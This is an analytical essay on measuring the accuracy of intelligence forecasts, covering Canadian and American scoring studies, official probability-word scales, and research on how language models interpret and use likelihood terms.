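- Do assessments that score well on tradecraft standards also turn out to be more accurate?
- Do the worst intelligence failures come from errors that a score would reveal, or from things that no score records, such as a question nobody asked?
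- Does keeping score make analysts and models forecast better, or does it teach them to choose easy questions and safe numbers?
- When a person has to sign an AI draft, does that person correct its bad probabilities more often than its good ones?

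## Whether intelligence judgments can be scored at all

Calibration can be measured only on judgments that can later be marked right or wrong, and American intelligence officers have argued since the 1950s about whether theirs can be. Between 1955 and 1962 the agencies reviewed their National Intelligence Estimates, the joint assessments they write for the president and other senior officials, to see how the judgments had held up. Marchio (2016), in *How good is your batting average?*, counts nearly 150 of these "validity studies". Most concluded that the main judgments had been sound, but they gave no percentages, and Marchio found no common standard for calling a judgment valid. Sherman Kent, whose office led the work, later wrote that he and his colleagues were "much relieved" when it gradually ended.

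Kent's deputy, Abbot Smith, set out the case against scoring in *On the Accuracy of National Intelligence Estimates* (1969), after trying it himself. He thought that nearly twenty years of estimates contained at least 25,000 judgments, most of them too easy to prove anything. Many others were impossible to check. The estimators might call something "possible", which was right whatever happened. They might write that a foreign leader was in serious trouble and never learn whether he had been, or predict how other countries would respond to an American action that the United States never took.

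Analysts raised similar objections with Lehner and colleagues four decades later. The main ones are that the wording is vague, that people dispute the outcomes, that each case is unique, and that a government that heeds a warning may prevent the predicted event.

The objection that events are unique is the easiest to answer, because an auditor can check all of a forecaster's 80% judgments together, even if some are about coups and others about elections. The objection has some force against a single overall score, which can hide a weakness in one subject. Marchio concludes, for example, that the early estimates were generally more accurate on things that could be counted than on politics. An auditor with enough forecasts should therefore score each subject separately. The other three objections are harder to answer, and the best evidence on them comes from Canada.

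### The Canadian record

Alan Barnes ran the Middle East and Africa division of the Intelligence Assessment Secretariat, which writes strategic assessments for the Canadian government. He had his analysts use a fixed set of probability words and record a number for each. According to an article by the behavioural scientist David Mandel in the magazine Policy Options, the numbers never appeared in the finished reports, but recording them reminded analysts what the words were supposed to mean. Barnes was already tracking outcomes when he met Mandel, who offered to do the statistics.

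Mandel and Barnes studied reports by fifteen analysts, dated March 2005 to December 2011, that contained 3,881 judgments. The analysts marked which of these were unconditional forecasts (those with no "if" attached), and a manager made the final decision. A forecast that appeared in both the key judgments and the body of a report counted once.

Two experts from outside the division then decided whether each event had happened. They divided the forecasts between them, but both coded the same fifty as a check and agreed on 90% of them. They could settle 1,562 of the 1,943 forecasts that had numerical probabilities. The outcomes of the other 20% or so were ambiguous, usually because the forecast was imprecise and the evidence was mixed. Mandel and Barnes also dropped 48 forecasts that came from teams or had missing data, which left 1,514.

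The Canadian forecasts had a Brier score of 0.074, which is the variance in outcomes (0.240) minus discrimination (0.182) plus calibration error (0.016). The forecasts therefore accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in Philip Tetlock's earlier research. Around 94% of the forecasts were on the correct side of 50%, and senior analysts discriminated better than junior ones.

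The main fault was underconfidence, because the probabilities were too close to 50%. On Mandel and Barnes's index, where negative values mean underconfidence, the median was −0.106 for harder forecasts and −0.044 for easier ones. It was −0.071 for forecasts that mattered more to policy and −0.044 for the rest. The result for harder forecasts surprised Mandel and Barnes, because people usually become more overconfident as questions get harder. They suggested that analysts who must defend their forecasts to managers and sceptical readers grow more cautious when the stakes are high.

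The results would mean little if the analysts had done badly on the forecasts that nobody could score. Mandel and Barnes therefore put the ambiguous cases back in, coding each outcome as 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75 depending on which way the evidence leaned, and the Brier score rose to 0.090. Separately, they assigned 50% to the roughly 16% of forecasts that had no number because the analyst had used a term like "could" or "might", which gave a score of 0.097.

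The check on ambiguous cases is lenient, because the maximum penalty for a forecast scored against an outcome of 0.5 is 0.25. Under the harsher assumption that the 381 ambiguous forecasts were no better than saying 50% every time, the overall score would be about 0.11, which is still less than half the variance. Vague wording made the record much smaller, but it probably doesn't explain why the record looks so good.

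### Were the questions too easy?

In *Judging political judgment*, Tetlock and Mellers (2014) welcomed the study but argued that the comparison with Tetlock's experts was unequal. Those experts answered anonymously and did worst on long-range forecasts, often of five years or more. The Canadian analysts were accountable for their forecasts, 59% of which looked less than six months ahead and 96% less than a year. On forecasts of similar length, the best teams in the US government's forecasting tournament scored about as well as the Canadians.

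Tetlock and Mellers also suspected that the questions were easy. More than half of the Canadian forecasts scored 0 or 0.01, meaning the analyst was right and was certain or nearly certain. Experts had classed 55% of the forecasts as "harder", but Tetlock and Mellers asked "Harder than what?", and the experts had made these ratings after the events. Someone who knows that Chinese and Japanese forces did not clash before a given date may call that an easy forecast, even if one nervous junior officer could have started a fight.

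A lopsided base rate is one common sign of an easy set, and the Canadian set doesn't have one. Its variance of 0.240 means that either 40% or 60% of the events happened. But this may partly reflect wording, because Mandel and Barnes counted "President X will not be elected" as an event that happens if X loses. Imagine ten countries, none of which has a coup. An analyst gives "there will be a coup" a 10% chance in five of them, and "there will be no coup" a 90% chance in the other five. Half of these "events" happen, and the forecasts account for 100% of the variation in outcomes, although the analyst has only said that change is unlikely. An auditor should therefore also score a simple rule that always predicts no change, and give an analyst or an AI model credit only for beating it.

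Mandel and Barnes examined question difficulty in a larger study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017). They extracted 3,622 forecasts and could code 2,013 of them by translating probability words into numbers. The forecasts were again very well calibrated, very good at discrimination, and underconfident. Key judgments scored as well as the rest. The near-certain forecasts discriminated worse than the less certain ones, whereas they should have discriminated best if easy questions explained the good results.

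Both findings make it less likely that the analysts did well only because their topics were easy, but neither is much evidence about forecasts made many years ahead. Researchers can score those too, once the outcomes are known. *Long range subjective probability* covers judgments that forecasters made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders.

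*Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) reviewed about a decade of the Canadian research and reported that the forecasts were highly accurate but underconfident, whether or not the analysts had assigned numbers. Mandel worked on all three publications and they cover one country's assessments, so they amount to one body of evidence. They still show that an agency can score its ordinary forecasts year after year without changing what its readers receive.

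### Correcting the numbers

The Canadian analysts had sorted likely from unlikely events well, so Mandel and Barnes could fix much of the remaining error by recalibration. They used a formula that pushes probabilities away from 50%:

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

Here f is the analyst's probability, t is the corrected one, and a controls the strength of the correction. If a is 1, nothing changes. Values above 1 make the forecasts more extreme, and values below 1 pull them towards 50%. Mandel and Barnes tried values from 1 to 3 and found that 2.2 gave the smallest calibration error.

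The formula is easier to follow in odds, which it raises to the power a. If a is 2.2, a forecast of 75%, or odds of 3 to 1, becomes odds of about 11.2 to 1, or a probability of about 92%. A forecast of 50% does not change, because its odds are 1 to 1.

With this correction, the typical gap between the stated probabilities and the observed frequencies fell from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. The Brier score improved much less, from 0.074 to about 0.060, because the formula leaves discrimination unchanged.

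The division's scale had no 92% on it, so Mandel and Barnes also rounded each corrected value to the nearest point on the scale. The gap was then 4.6 points, almost as small as without rounding. But this rounding turns 75% into 90% and 90% into 100%. A minister would read that something is certain when the analyst had written only "almost certain", and a single failure would prove the assessment wrong.

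The improvement is also somewhat overstated, because Mandel and Barnes chose the value 2.2 using the same forecasts they used to measure the improvement. They advised other agencies to study their own forecasts before adopting the correction. They also noted that readers who know a source is underconfident may already be adjusting for it, and would have to be told to stop. The same cautions apply to an AI model. An agency that replaces its model would need to fit the correction again, since the new model may be overconfident.

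### Scoring forecasts that have no numbers

Few agencies have a file of recorded numbers like the Canadian one. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues, most of them at MITRE, therefore developed a way to score forecasts expressed in words, described in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* (2012). They listed every unconditional forecast in a document, keeping close to its original wording. Several readers then wrote down the probability that the document implied, regardless of their own views, and the researchers averaged the answers. Separate judges, who saw neither the document nor the readers' numbers, looked into whether each event had happened and could answer true, false, leaning true, leaning false, or don't know. The researchers could then calculate the usual scores.

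One document in the study was a 2007 US estimate on Iraq, which said that outside actors were "not likely to be a major driver of violence". Two readers put the probability of this at 80% and 85%, and a third gave no answer. One judge decided that outside actors had been a major driver and the other didn't know, so the forecast counted as a miss. The estimate also discussed whether Turkey would eliminate a Kurdish safe haven in northern Iraq. Readers put the implied probability at 30%, 50% and 70%, but the forecast received no score because the judges disagreed about whether it had happened.

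The team applied the method to fourteen documents: two declassified US estimates and twelve forecasts from the private companies Stratfor and Jane's. These contained 237 forecasts, and the judges determined the outcomes of 187. On average, the implied probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about 11 percentage points. For instance, events that readers understood to be about 90% likely happened 80% of the time.

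The forecasts accounted for 28% of the variation in outcomes, so discrimination was weaker than in the Canadian study. Lehner, Michelson and their colleagues say this is largely because authors tend to mention things they consider likely but not obvious. As a result, 61% of the implied probabilities were between 70% and 90%, which leaves little room to distinguish one event from another. An AI model that drafts in the same style would have the same problem, and its discrimination score would partly reflect that style.

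#### Disputed outcomes

When two judges both gave a verdict, they agreed 79% of the time. If judges make mistakes independently and equally often, each must be right about 88% of the time, because 0.88² + 0.12² is about 0.79. These random mistakes usually make a forecaster look overconfident. If 75% of a set of events happened and a judge is right 90% of the time, the judge will record 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%, as having happened.

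The researchers corrected for this, and the figure for events called 90% likely rose from 80% to 84%. Disputes over outcomes therefore made the scores less accurate but still usable. This holds only if the judges don't know what the document predicted. A judge who knows the forecast may lean towards it, and no simple correction removes that error.

#### When readers disagree about the forecast

The method works less well when readers can't agree on what a report predicts. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tried a version of it on 41 reports that US agencies regarded as high quality. They turned passages from the reports into 99 questions and had five experienced analysts read the reports and give the probabilities the reports implied. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two analysts answered, their answers differed by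 50 percentage points or more.

Stastny and Lehner also posted the questions on a prediction market run inside the US intelligence agencies. Participants traded points on whether events would happen, and the price served as the market's forecast. On average, the market's probabilities differed from the outcome by 0.302, and the reports' implied probabilities differed by 0.416. The market could use later news, but its advantage was no larger when more time had passed since a report came out. Both were poorly calibrated and predicted too many events. Of 24 events to which the reports seemed to give a 60% to 80% chance, only eight happened.

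Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell if the US intelligence community prediction market*, objected that the readers had given their own forecasts just before interpreting each report, and that their opinions had probably influenced their interpretations. Their forecasts and interpretations had a correlation of 0.52. The readers' initial forecasts had a Brier score of 0.194, against 0.188 for the market and 0.252 for the probabilities they attributed to the reports. Five people working alone had done about as well as the market, so the comparison was poor evidence that crowds beat experts.

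In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) replied that any two forecasts of the same events tend to correlate. For example, your own guesses of next year's monthly temperatures in Toronto will agree closely with a weather site's forecast because both are higher in summer. To allow for this, they compared each reader's opinions with the other readers' interpretations. The average correlation between opinions and interpretations was 0.43 for the same reader and 0.26 for different readers. From this difference, they estimated that bias explained roughly 12% of the variation in interpretations. They also said they had intended to score the reports as readers understood them, regardless of what the writers meant.

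This is a good answer on bias, but Mandel's point about the market still holds. The low base rate also matters. According to the counts in Stastny and Lehner's calibration table, only about 18 of the 99 events happened. Someone who answered 50% to every question would have scored 0.25, roughly the same as the reports. Someone who knew the base rate and answered 18% every time would have scored about 0.15, better than the market. Perhaps the report writers expected too many events to happen, or perhaps readers took phrases like "cannot rule out" to mean a higher probability than the writers intended. Without the writers' own probabilities, nobody can tell which.

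If an AI drafts an assessment and its own probabilities are on file, an auditor can score them separately from readers' interpretations of the text. The two can differ greatly. Smith recalled that the 1962 estimate on Cuba never said outright that Soviet missiles there were improbable, but conveyed this mainly through its tone. Robert Kennedy remembered it as ruling them out "without reservation".

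### Warnings that prevent what they predict

In 1955 an American intelligence estimate suggested that Brazil would move further to the left. Two years later, reviewers found a moderate government and partly credited the American decision to send substantial economic aid. According to Marchio, reviewers of the estimates on India met the same difficulty, because some forecasts had failed after a sharp change in American policy that the estimates themselves might have helped to cause.

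Acting on warnings could severely distort an agency's score. Suppose an agency gives each of twenty planned attacks a 70% chance, and fourteen would go ahead if nobody acted. The government uses the warnings to stop five of those. Only nine attacks, or 45%, take place, so the agency looks badly overconfident even though its warnings were accurate.

To test whether forecasts distort their own scores by affecting events, Lehner and colleagues suggested having independent judges sort forecasts into those that clearly affected events, those that may have, and those that clearly did not, and then comparing the accuracy of the three groups. They reported seeing no hint of this problem in the first ten documents they scored, but that is weak evidence. At six of the seven probability levels they examined, events happened less often than the documents implied. Overconfidence could explain that shortfall,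 but so could governments acting on warnings and preventing the events.

Even after the forecasts are sorted, the ones governments ignored aren't a fair sample of the agency's work, because governments are more likely to act on warnings that seem urgent and credible. An analyst could instead make the forecast conditional on the government not acting: "If the government does nothing, there is a 70% chance of an attack." This tells the minister more, but the forecast can't be scored if the government acts. The auditor has to set such forecasts aside and should report how many there were.

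How much it matters that an assessment can change the events it forecasts probably depends on whose assessment it is. A Canadian assessment of the Middle East is less likely to change events there than an American one, so this problem may have had little effect on the Canadian scores. It would most affect the scores for forecasts of a government's own operations, or of attacks the government can stop.

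### Underconfident analysts and overconfident officials

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) gives a very different picture of professional judgment. It reports a survey in which 1,894 national security officials, both military and civilian, from more than forty NATO allies and partners made 63,130 probability assessments. When they put a 90% chance on a statement, it was true only 57% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always answering 50%. The officials had some sense of which statements were more likely to be true, but 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain every time.

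They were also too ready to believe the claims they were asked about. Friedman asked some of them to estimate the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others the chance that ISIS had killed more. The average answers to each pair should add up to 100%, but over 280 questions they came to 110%.

Neither the kind of question nor inexperience with numbers explains the contrast with Canada. Most of Friedman's questions were about present facts, but the officials were even more overconfident about the future. When a randomly chosen group answered in words instead of numbers, the statements they called "almost certain" were true 68% of the time.

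A better explanation is that the two studies measured different things. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions on their first impressions, and he cautions that the results reflect intuition, not finished analysis. The Canadian forecasts came from regional specialists, and a manager and often other colleagues reviewed each one before release. Lack of feedback may also have hurt the officials' scores. Friedman had a random group spend about two minutes reading about the overconfidence of earlier participants, and they averaged 0.274, which was better than the 0.291 of those who had not read it. Almost all of the improvement came from greater caution.

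Review by colleagues can't be the whole explanation, though, because analysts from several agencies had contributed to the reports that Stastny and Lehner studied, and those reports were still poorly calibrated. Friedman also describes Nicholas Miller's work on 199 judgments from US estimates about nuclear proliferation, which were quite overconfident at first but improved over time.

Who chose the questions may matter as much as who reviewed the answers. The Canadian analysts decided which forecasts to make, and the MITRE team scored forecasts as originally worded. Both sets were well calibrated. Friedman wrote his own questions, and Stastny and Lehner built theirs from passages that often only raised a possibility. Both of those sets showed heavy overprediction. Analysts who can choose their questions will tend to write about what they know, while an outsider may ask about subjects those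 analysts know little about. This evidence is inconclusive because the best tournament teams did well on questions other people had written, and none of these studies changed one factor while holding the others fixed. But an agency should be wary of assuming that a model well calibrated on forecasts it chose to include in a draft will be equally well calibrated on a minister's questions.

The contrast also shows that it would be dangerous to apply one group's correction to another. The Canadian formula would raise the officials' 90% to more than 99%, for statements that were true 57% of the time.

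### How much of an assessment stays unscored

The Canadian study gives the fullest account of what happens to the judgments in a set of real assessments.

| Type of judgment | Share of all 3,881 |
|---|---|
| Explanation of past or present events | 25% |
| Conditional forecast ("if X happens, then Y is likely") | 15% |
| Unconditional forecast with no number | 10% |
| Forecast with a number but an ambiguous outcome | 10% |
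| Forecast with a number and a clear outcome | 40% |

About 60% of the judgments therefore went unscored, in a division whose manager had set out to make scoring possible. Other attempts also left many forecasts unscored, although they started from forecasts rather than all judgments. In the larger Canadian study, 44% of the forecasts were uncodable. The MITRE team's judges couldn't settle 21% of theirs. Marchio describes a running score that US officials kept for a year in the 1970s, in which half of the events never resolved. Some of the other predictions were so safe that a reviewer compared them to predicting the sunrise.

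Much of this loss comes from how people write. Stastny and Lehner wrote detailed rules for most of their questions before the outcomes were known, and only two of the 105 questions they began with proved impossible to resolve. If the Canadian analysts had given every unconditional forecast a number and such a rule, the share they could score might have risen from 40% to nearly 60%. An agency could require both from an AI model before accepting its draft.

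The other 40% is harder to score. Some conditional forecasts can be scored once their condition is met, but explanations rarely can, because later events may never show whether an analyst was right about why a ceasefire collapsed, for example. An agency still needs someone to check the sources and argument behind those judgments.

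## Whether "likely" means the same to the model, the analyst and the reader

An auditor has to turn "likely" into a number before scoring it, but writers and readers of assessments often have different numbers in mind. Sherman Kent learned this from an estimate his own office had just finished.

In March 1951 the American agencies judged that "an attack on Yugoslavia in 1951 should be considered a serious possibility". In his 1964 article *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls that a few days later the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said his own estimate was about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This surprised the chairman, whose staff had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording what odds they had had in mind. One said about 20 to 80,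 another 80 to 20, and the rest were in between.

No attack came, so the most doubtful board member would get a Brier score of 0.04 for that sentence, Kent 0.42 and the most alarmed member 0.64.

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Maxwell Foster, tried to fix the problem with a chart. They first chose eleven phrases and attached odds to them, but decided that the distinctions were finer than the evidence could support. Their second attempt began with the numbers and had only five steps:

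- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

Kent's chart left out "possible". He wanted analysts to save the word for important things that were neither certain nor impossible and whose odds nobody could estimate. He also wanted them never to put an adjective in front of it, which would have ruled out "serious possibility".

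The chart had flaws. It had no phrase for 15%, and although Kent listed "unlikely" as a synonym for "probably not", his note to readers put "unlikely" at about one in four. But most of the resistance came from colleagues he called "poets", who thought he was giving language false precision. Kent admitted that many readers were poets too and would miss a precise writer's meaning. He gave up on printing the chart in every estimate.

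### The American and British scales

The United States and Britain now have official scales for expressing likelihood. ODNI's Directive 203 requires American analysts to use one of two sets of seven terms. Britain's Probability Yardstick, in the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), also has seven steps, and all its figures are approximate.

| US terms | US range | UK terms | UK range |
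|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | above 0 to 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | 55–75% |
| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | 80–90% |
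| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | 95% to just under 100% |

The American ranges share endpoints, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". The British ranges have gaps between them. The gaps hardly matter to an analyst who estimates in steps of five points, because only 50% lacks a term. But a model that produces 78% has to round it before a term applies.

American and British analysts also use the same words differently. American analysts call an event with a 42% chance "unlikely", while British analysts call it a "realistic possibility". A British minister who reads "unlikely" in an American assessment may therefore think of 30% when the analyst meant 42%.

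Even within the United States, there has been more than one scale. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) describes the 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the presidential election, which included a chart with seven equally spaced steps. On that chart 75% is "very likely", but in Directive 203 it is "likely". The key judgments used none of the chart's terms and gave levels of confidence instead, so readers had to guess how probable the agencies thought each claim was.

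Analysts may often ignore the official scale. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst estimates that, of the thousands of assessments they had written and edited, only a tiny percentage used the framework in Directive 203. The former analyst proposes four broader bands and argues that analysts would use them more often. This is one person's impression, but if it is right, an auditor who looks up "likely" in the directive will often apply a definition that the writer wasn't following.

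Auditors have a reason to care about this because Directive 203's standard on accuracy includes the idea that customers should receive the message the analyst intended to send. But the directive doesn't require assessments to print the percentages. The British guidance shows the yardstick as it appears in assessments, and the UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* tell analysts to explain any other probability language they use.

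### How people read the words

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, a survey from the same year as Kent's article, found general agreement about "probable" and some of its equivalents, but much disagreement about other terms. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) reports that the statisticians Mosteller and Youtz later combined 20 studies covering 52 expressions and found that different populations broadly agreed on most of them.

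The main exception was "possible". Some people put it near zero and others near 50%, so the average of about 37% describes few readers. Two people can disagree about a word even when their groups' averages match. Kent's board might well have had the same average as another board, and its members would still have been up to 60 points apart.

People's interpretations of negative words such as "unlikely" also match official guidelines less consistently than their interpretations of positive words. Petridis and colleagues cite this finding from a study of the general public by Wintle and colleagues. It is a problem for intelligence agencies because many of the events they warn about have a chance below 50%.

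A printed scale shows readers what range the writer intended. But a minister has to realise that "unlikely" is a technical term, look it up, and accept the chart's definition over the meaning they are used to. An agency could test whether a scale works by giving the same assessment to three groups of officials, one with no scale, one with a scale on the back page and one with percentages beside each term. It would then ask each group what probabilities they understood.

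Misunderstandings can also accumulate, because analysts rely on earlier reports and a misreading in one can compound errors in the next (Dhami, 2018). A model that drafts from hundreds of old reports would be exposed to this risk many times over.

The best-known such misreading concerned the 1961 plan to land Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs. According to Friedman and colleagues, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately gave the plan about a 30% chance of success, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance". The report's author, General David Gray, thought people would take this to mean "not too good", but Kennedy thought the odds were favourable and approved the landing.

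### What rounding to a few words costs

Even readers who know the scale lose some information, because "likely" covers a range of probabilities. Friedman and colleagues measured the loss using 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions in the US government's forecasting tournament. They replaced each forecast with the midpoint of its band, so that 78% became 67.5%, the middle of "likely" in Directive 203, and then rescored the forecasts. The table shows how much the average Brier score worsened for everyone and for superforecasters, whom the organisers selected each year as the most accurate 2%.

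| Forecasts rounded to | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three bands, like confidence levels | 11.8% | 236% |
| Two bands, like "we judge" and its opposite | 31.4% | 562% |

Most people lose little accuracy when their forecasts are rounded to the midpoints of the seven official bands. If a forecast of 78% is accurate, its expected penalty is 0.78 × 0.22, or about 0.172. Rounding it to 67.5%, the midpoint of its band, adds the square of the 10.5-point change, or about 0.011. Rounding moves no forecast within the directive's bands by more than 12.5 points, so it never adds more than about 0.016 to an accurate forecaster's expected penalty.

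Superforecasters lose more because many of their forecasts are close to 0% or 100%, where the expected penalty is so small that rounding can raise it by a large percentage. An accurate forecast of 1% has an expected penalty of about 0.01. Rounding it to 7%, the middle of the lowest of seven equal bands, raises that penalty by about 38%. Rounding it to 3%, the middle of the directive's narrower band, raises it by only about 4%. A few questions also account for much of the superforecasters' average loss, since their median loss under the directive was 1.7%.

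The forecasts looked ahead only 76 days on average, and the participants were volunteers. The more important limitation is that the rounding was a simulation, which assumed that every reader took each word to mean the exact middle of its band, as real readers don't. If an accurate 30% reaches the reader as 50%, the expected penalty rises 19%, from 0.21 to 0.25. A mistake like Kennedy's therefore raises the penalty much more than ordinary rounding to the official terms does.

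### How models use the words

Early studies found that models used words such as "likely" roughly as people do. *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Tang, Shen and Kejriwal, 2024) reported that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 matched human estimates for some English expressions but not all.

Petridis and colleagues tested a larger and newer group of 19 models, from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model ten times to give a number from 0 to 100 for each of 11 expressions, and compared the answers with Mosteller and Youtz's human averages. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and they almost always gave 0, 50 and 100 for "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

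The models read most of the other words as more probable than people did. The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. The averages for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to about 96 for models and 85 for people. If a model also writes this way, a typical reader will take "unlikely" in its warnings to mean a lower probability than the model estimated.

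Asking for an explanation made most models' answers steadier but did not remove the upward shift. Occasionally it made answers much worse. In one trial, a small OpenAI model rated "almost certain" at 1% because it estimated how often anyone would type the exact text of the prompt.

The human averages come from studies much older than the models, so some of the difference may reflect changes in how people talk. Petridis and colleagues also used only one wording of their basic instruction.

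#### From number to word and back

In a second test, the researchers gave each model a random number, asked for a word that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number that word meant. The average error ranged from 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 to 27.7 for Llama3-8B, a small open model. A model that always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average, and four models did worse.

Some error is unavoidable with a limited vocabulary. Someone who applied Directive 203 perfectly, and read each term as the middle of its band, would be off by about 4.6 points on random numbers like these. The best models have about the same error when they choose their own words. But this shows only that a model is consistent with itself, and a model could do well while using every word differently from its readers.

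#### When the model has its own opinion

A model's belief about a claim affects how it interprets the words used to express uncertainty about it. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked ten models what probability another speaker had in mind when using such words. Seven interpreted them much as people do, but their answers depended considerably more than people's did on whether the statement was true. They gave the same word a higher probability when they believed the statement.

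Hindsight can bias the results when an agency uses AI to extract probabilities from old reports. If a report called a coup "unlikely" and the model's training data shows that the coup happened, the model may assign the report a higher probability than the author intended, making the forecast look better than it was. Mandel raised a similar objection about the human readers in Stastny and Lehner's study.

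#### What the words are worth in practice

Another way to find out what a model means by a word is to measure how often its answers are right when it uses that word. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, did this with mathematics, science and medical questions. Their method assigns each expression of likelihood the number that best predicts which answers are correct. In the simplest case, when each answer contains only one expression, that number is the share of those answers that were right. They found that words like "possible" often express less doubt when models use them than when people do, which agrees with the result from Petridis and colleagues.

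An auditor could make the same kind of dictionary for AI-drafted assessments. If 70% of the events a model called "likely" happened, readers could take its "likely" to mean 70%. But the auditor couldn't use those events to test the model's calibration, because the dictionary would make the calibration error zero however carelessly the model chose its words.

#### Putting a known number into words

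An agency might have one program estimate a probability and a language model write it up. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, simulated this arrangement with nine models, asking them to describe sets of predicted probabilities using a fixed list of seven likelihood terms. The models usually gave the same answer to the same input, but they did not reliably match stronger words to higher numbers. They were even worse at describing how uncertain the estimate itself was, a task that resembles rating analytic confidence. Giving them the exact figures did not solve the problem.

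Most of the nine models were small, though they included GPT-5.4. "Miscalibrated" here refers to a measure that checked whether a model's words followed the order of the numbers and deducted marks if the model never used some of the terms. A model could therefore get a poor mark without calling an 80% chance "unlikely". It could also do well while using every word for probabilities ten percentage points too high.

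Training can improve a model's choice of hedging words. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) describes training that matches those words to published averages of how people read them. But an agency that uses an official scale hardly needs a language model to choose the word, since ordinary software can look up 72% in a table and insert "likely".

These experiments used single words, isolated statements or fairly short answers. None had a model follow Directive 203 or the British yardstick through a twenty-page assessment, where more can go wrong. A model might use "likely" correctly in the key judgments but loosely on page 15, copy the word from a source that followed another scale, or use "could" and "may", which neither scale defines. It might also put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, which Directive 203 forbids because readers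 confuse the two.

### Which number the audit should score

Suppose a model drafting a British assessment estimates a 30% chance that a military government will fall within six months. It follows the yardstick and writes "unlikely". The editor worries that the minister will stop reading at that word and changes it to "a realistic possibility", which the minister takes to mean 50%.

The editor's worry is reasonable. Kent noted in a footnote that a 30% chance of something important is highly significant, but that calling it "improbable" or "unlikely" will probably sound more negative than the writer intends. However, the editor's phrase officially means 40% to just under 50%, so it overstates a 30% chance.

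There are now three numbers for one forecast, counting the published phrase as 45%.

| Whose number | Probability | Score if the government falls | Score if it survives | Expected score if 30% is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's | 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| The published phrase | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| The minister's | 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

If the government falls, the minister's misreading gets the best score of the three. An auditor who looked only at this case might praise the editor for improving the draft. Over many such cases, the model's 30% would score best if it was accurate.

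The auditor should score the 30% as the model's forecast and the 45% as the agency's, because the agency published a phrase that its own scale defines. The minister's 50% belongs in neither record because no one at the agency made that forecast. It measures how well the agency communicates, and an auditor can collect such numbers by asking a sample of readers what they understood.

Which of these errors matters most depends on the probability at which the minister would act. If the minister would evacuate the embassy at 40%, the editor's change triggered the evacuation, and the five points added by the minister's misreading made no difference. If the threshold was 48%, the misreading triggered it.

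The auditor also needs to know why the editor changed the word. If the editor had seen new evidence and believed the chance was 45%, the change was a forecast, and the editor should be accountable for it. If the editor agreed with the 30% and only wanted the minister's attention, the change misstated the probability. The editor would have done better to write that the government's fall was unlikely, at about 30%, but would endanger British staff.

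All this depends on a saved copy of the model's number. Asking the model later what it meant by "unlikely" would add the round-trip error, and perhaps the model's knowledge of the outcome would affect its answer. Using the middle of the band is safer but counts the scale's rounding as the model's error. For example, if a model means 74% whenever it writes "likely", an auditor who counts the word as 65% will find the model underconfident even if its numbers are perfectly calibrated. Without a saved number, the auditor would have to rely on panels of readers, as the MITRE researchers did.

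### Words, numbers or both

The British guidance gives the usual official reason for preferring words, which is that a figure such as 55% would look too precise when most judgments don't come from quantitative data. This concern may be greater with AI, because a reader may assume that a computer calculated the 55% rigorously. Dhami also reports that people generally prefer to express their own uncertainty in words.

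American experience shows that readers can accept numbers, but also that agencies can lose interest in them. Marchio (2014), in *If the Weatherman Can*, describes how the Defense Intelligence Agency began printing percentages in some of its reports in January 1976, partly because its leaders thought analysts should be able to give them as weather forecasters did. The agency also graded confidence in the sources from A to C. It asked 750 readers about the trial, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, but few liked the letter grades. The survey recorded only the opinions of those who chose to answer, so it doesn't show that readers understood the reports better.

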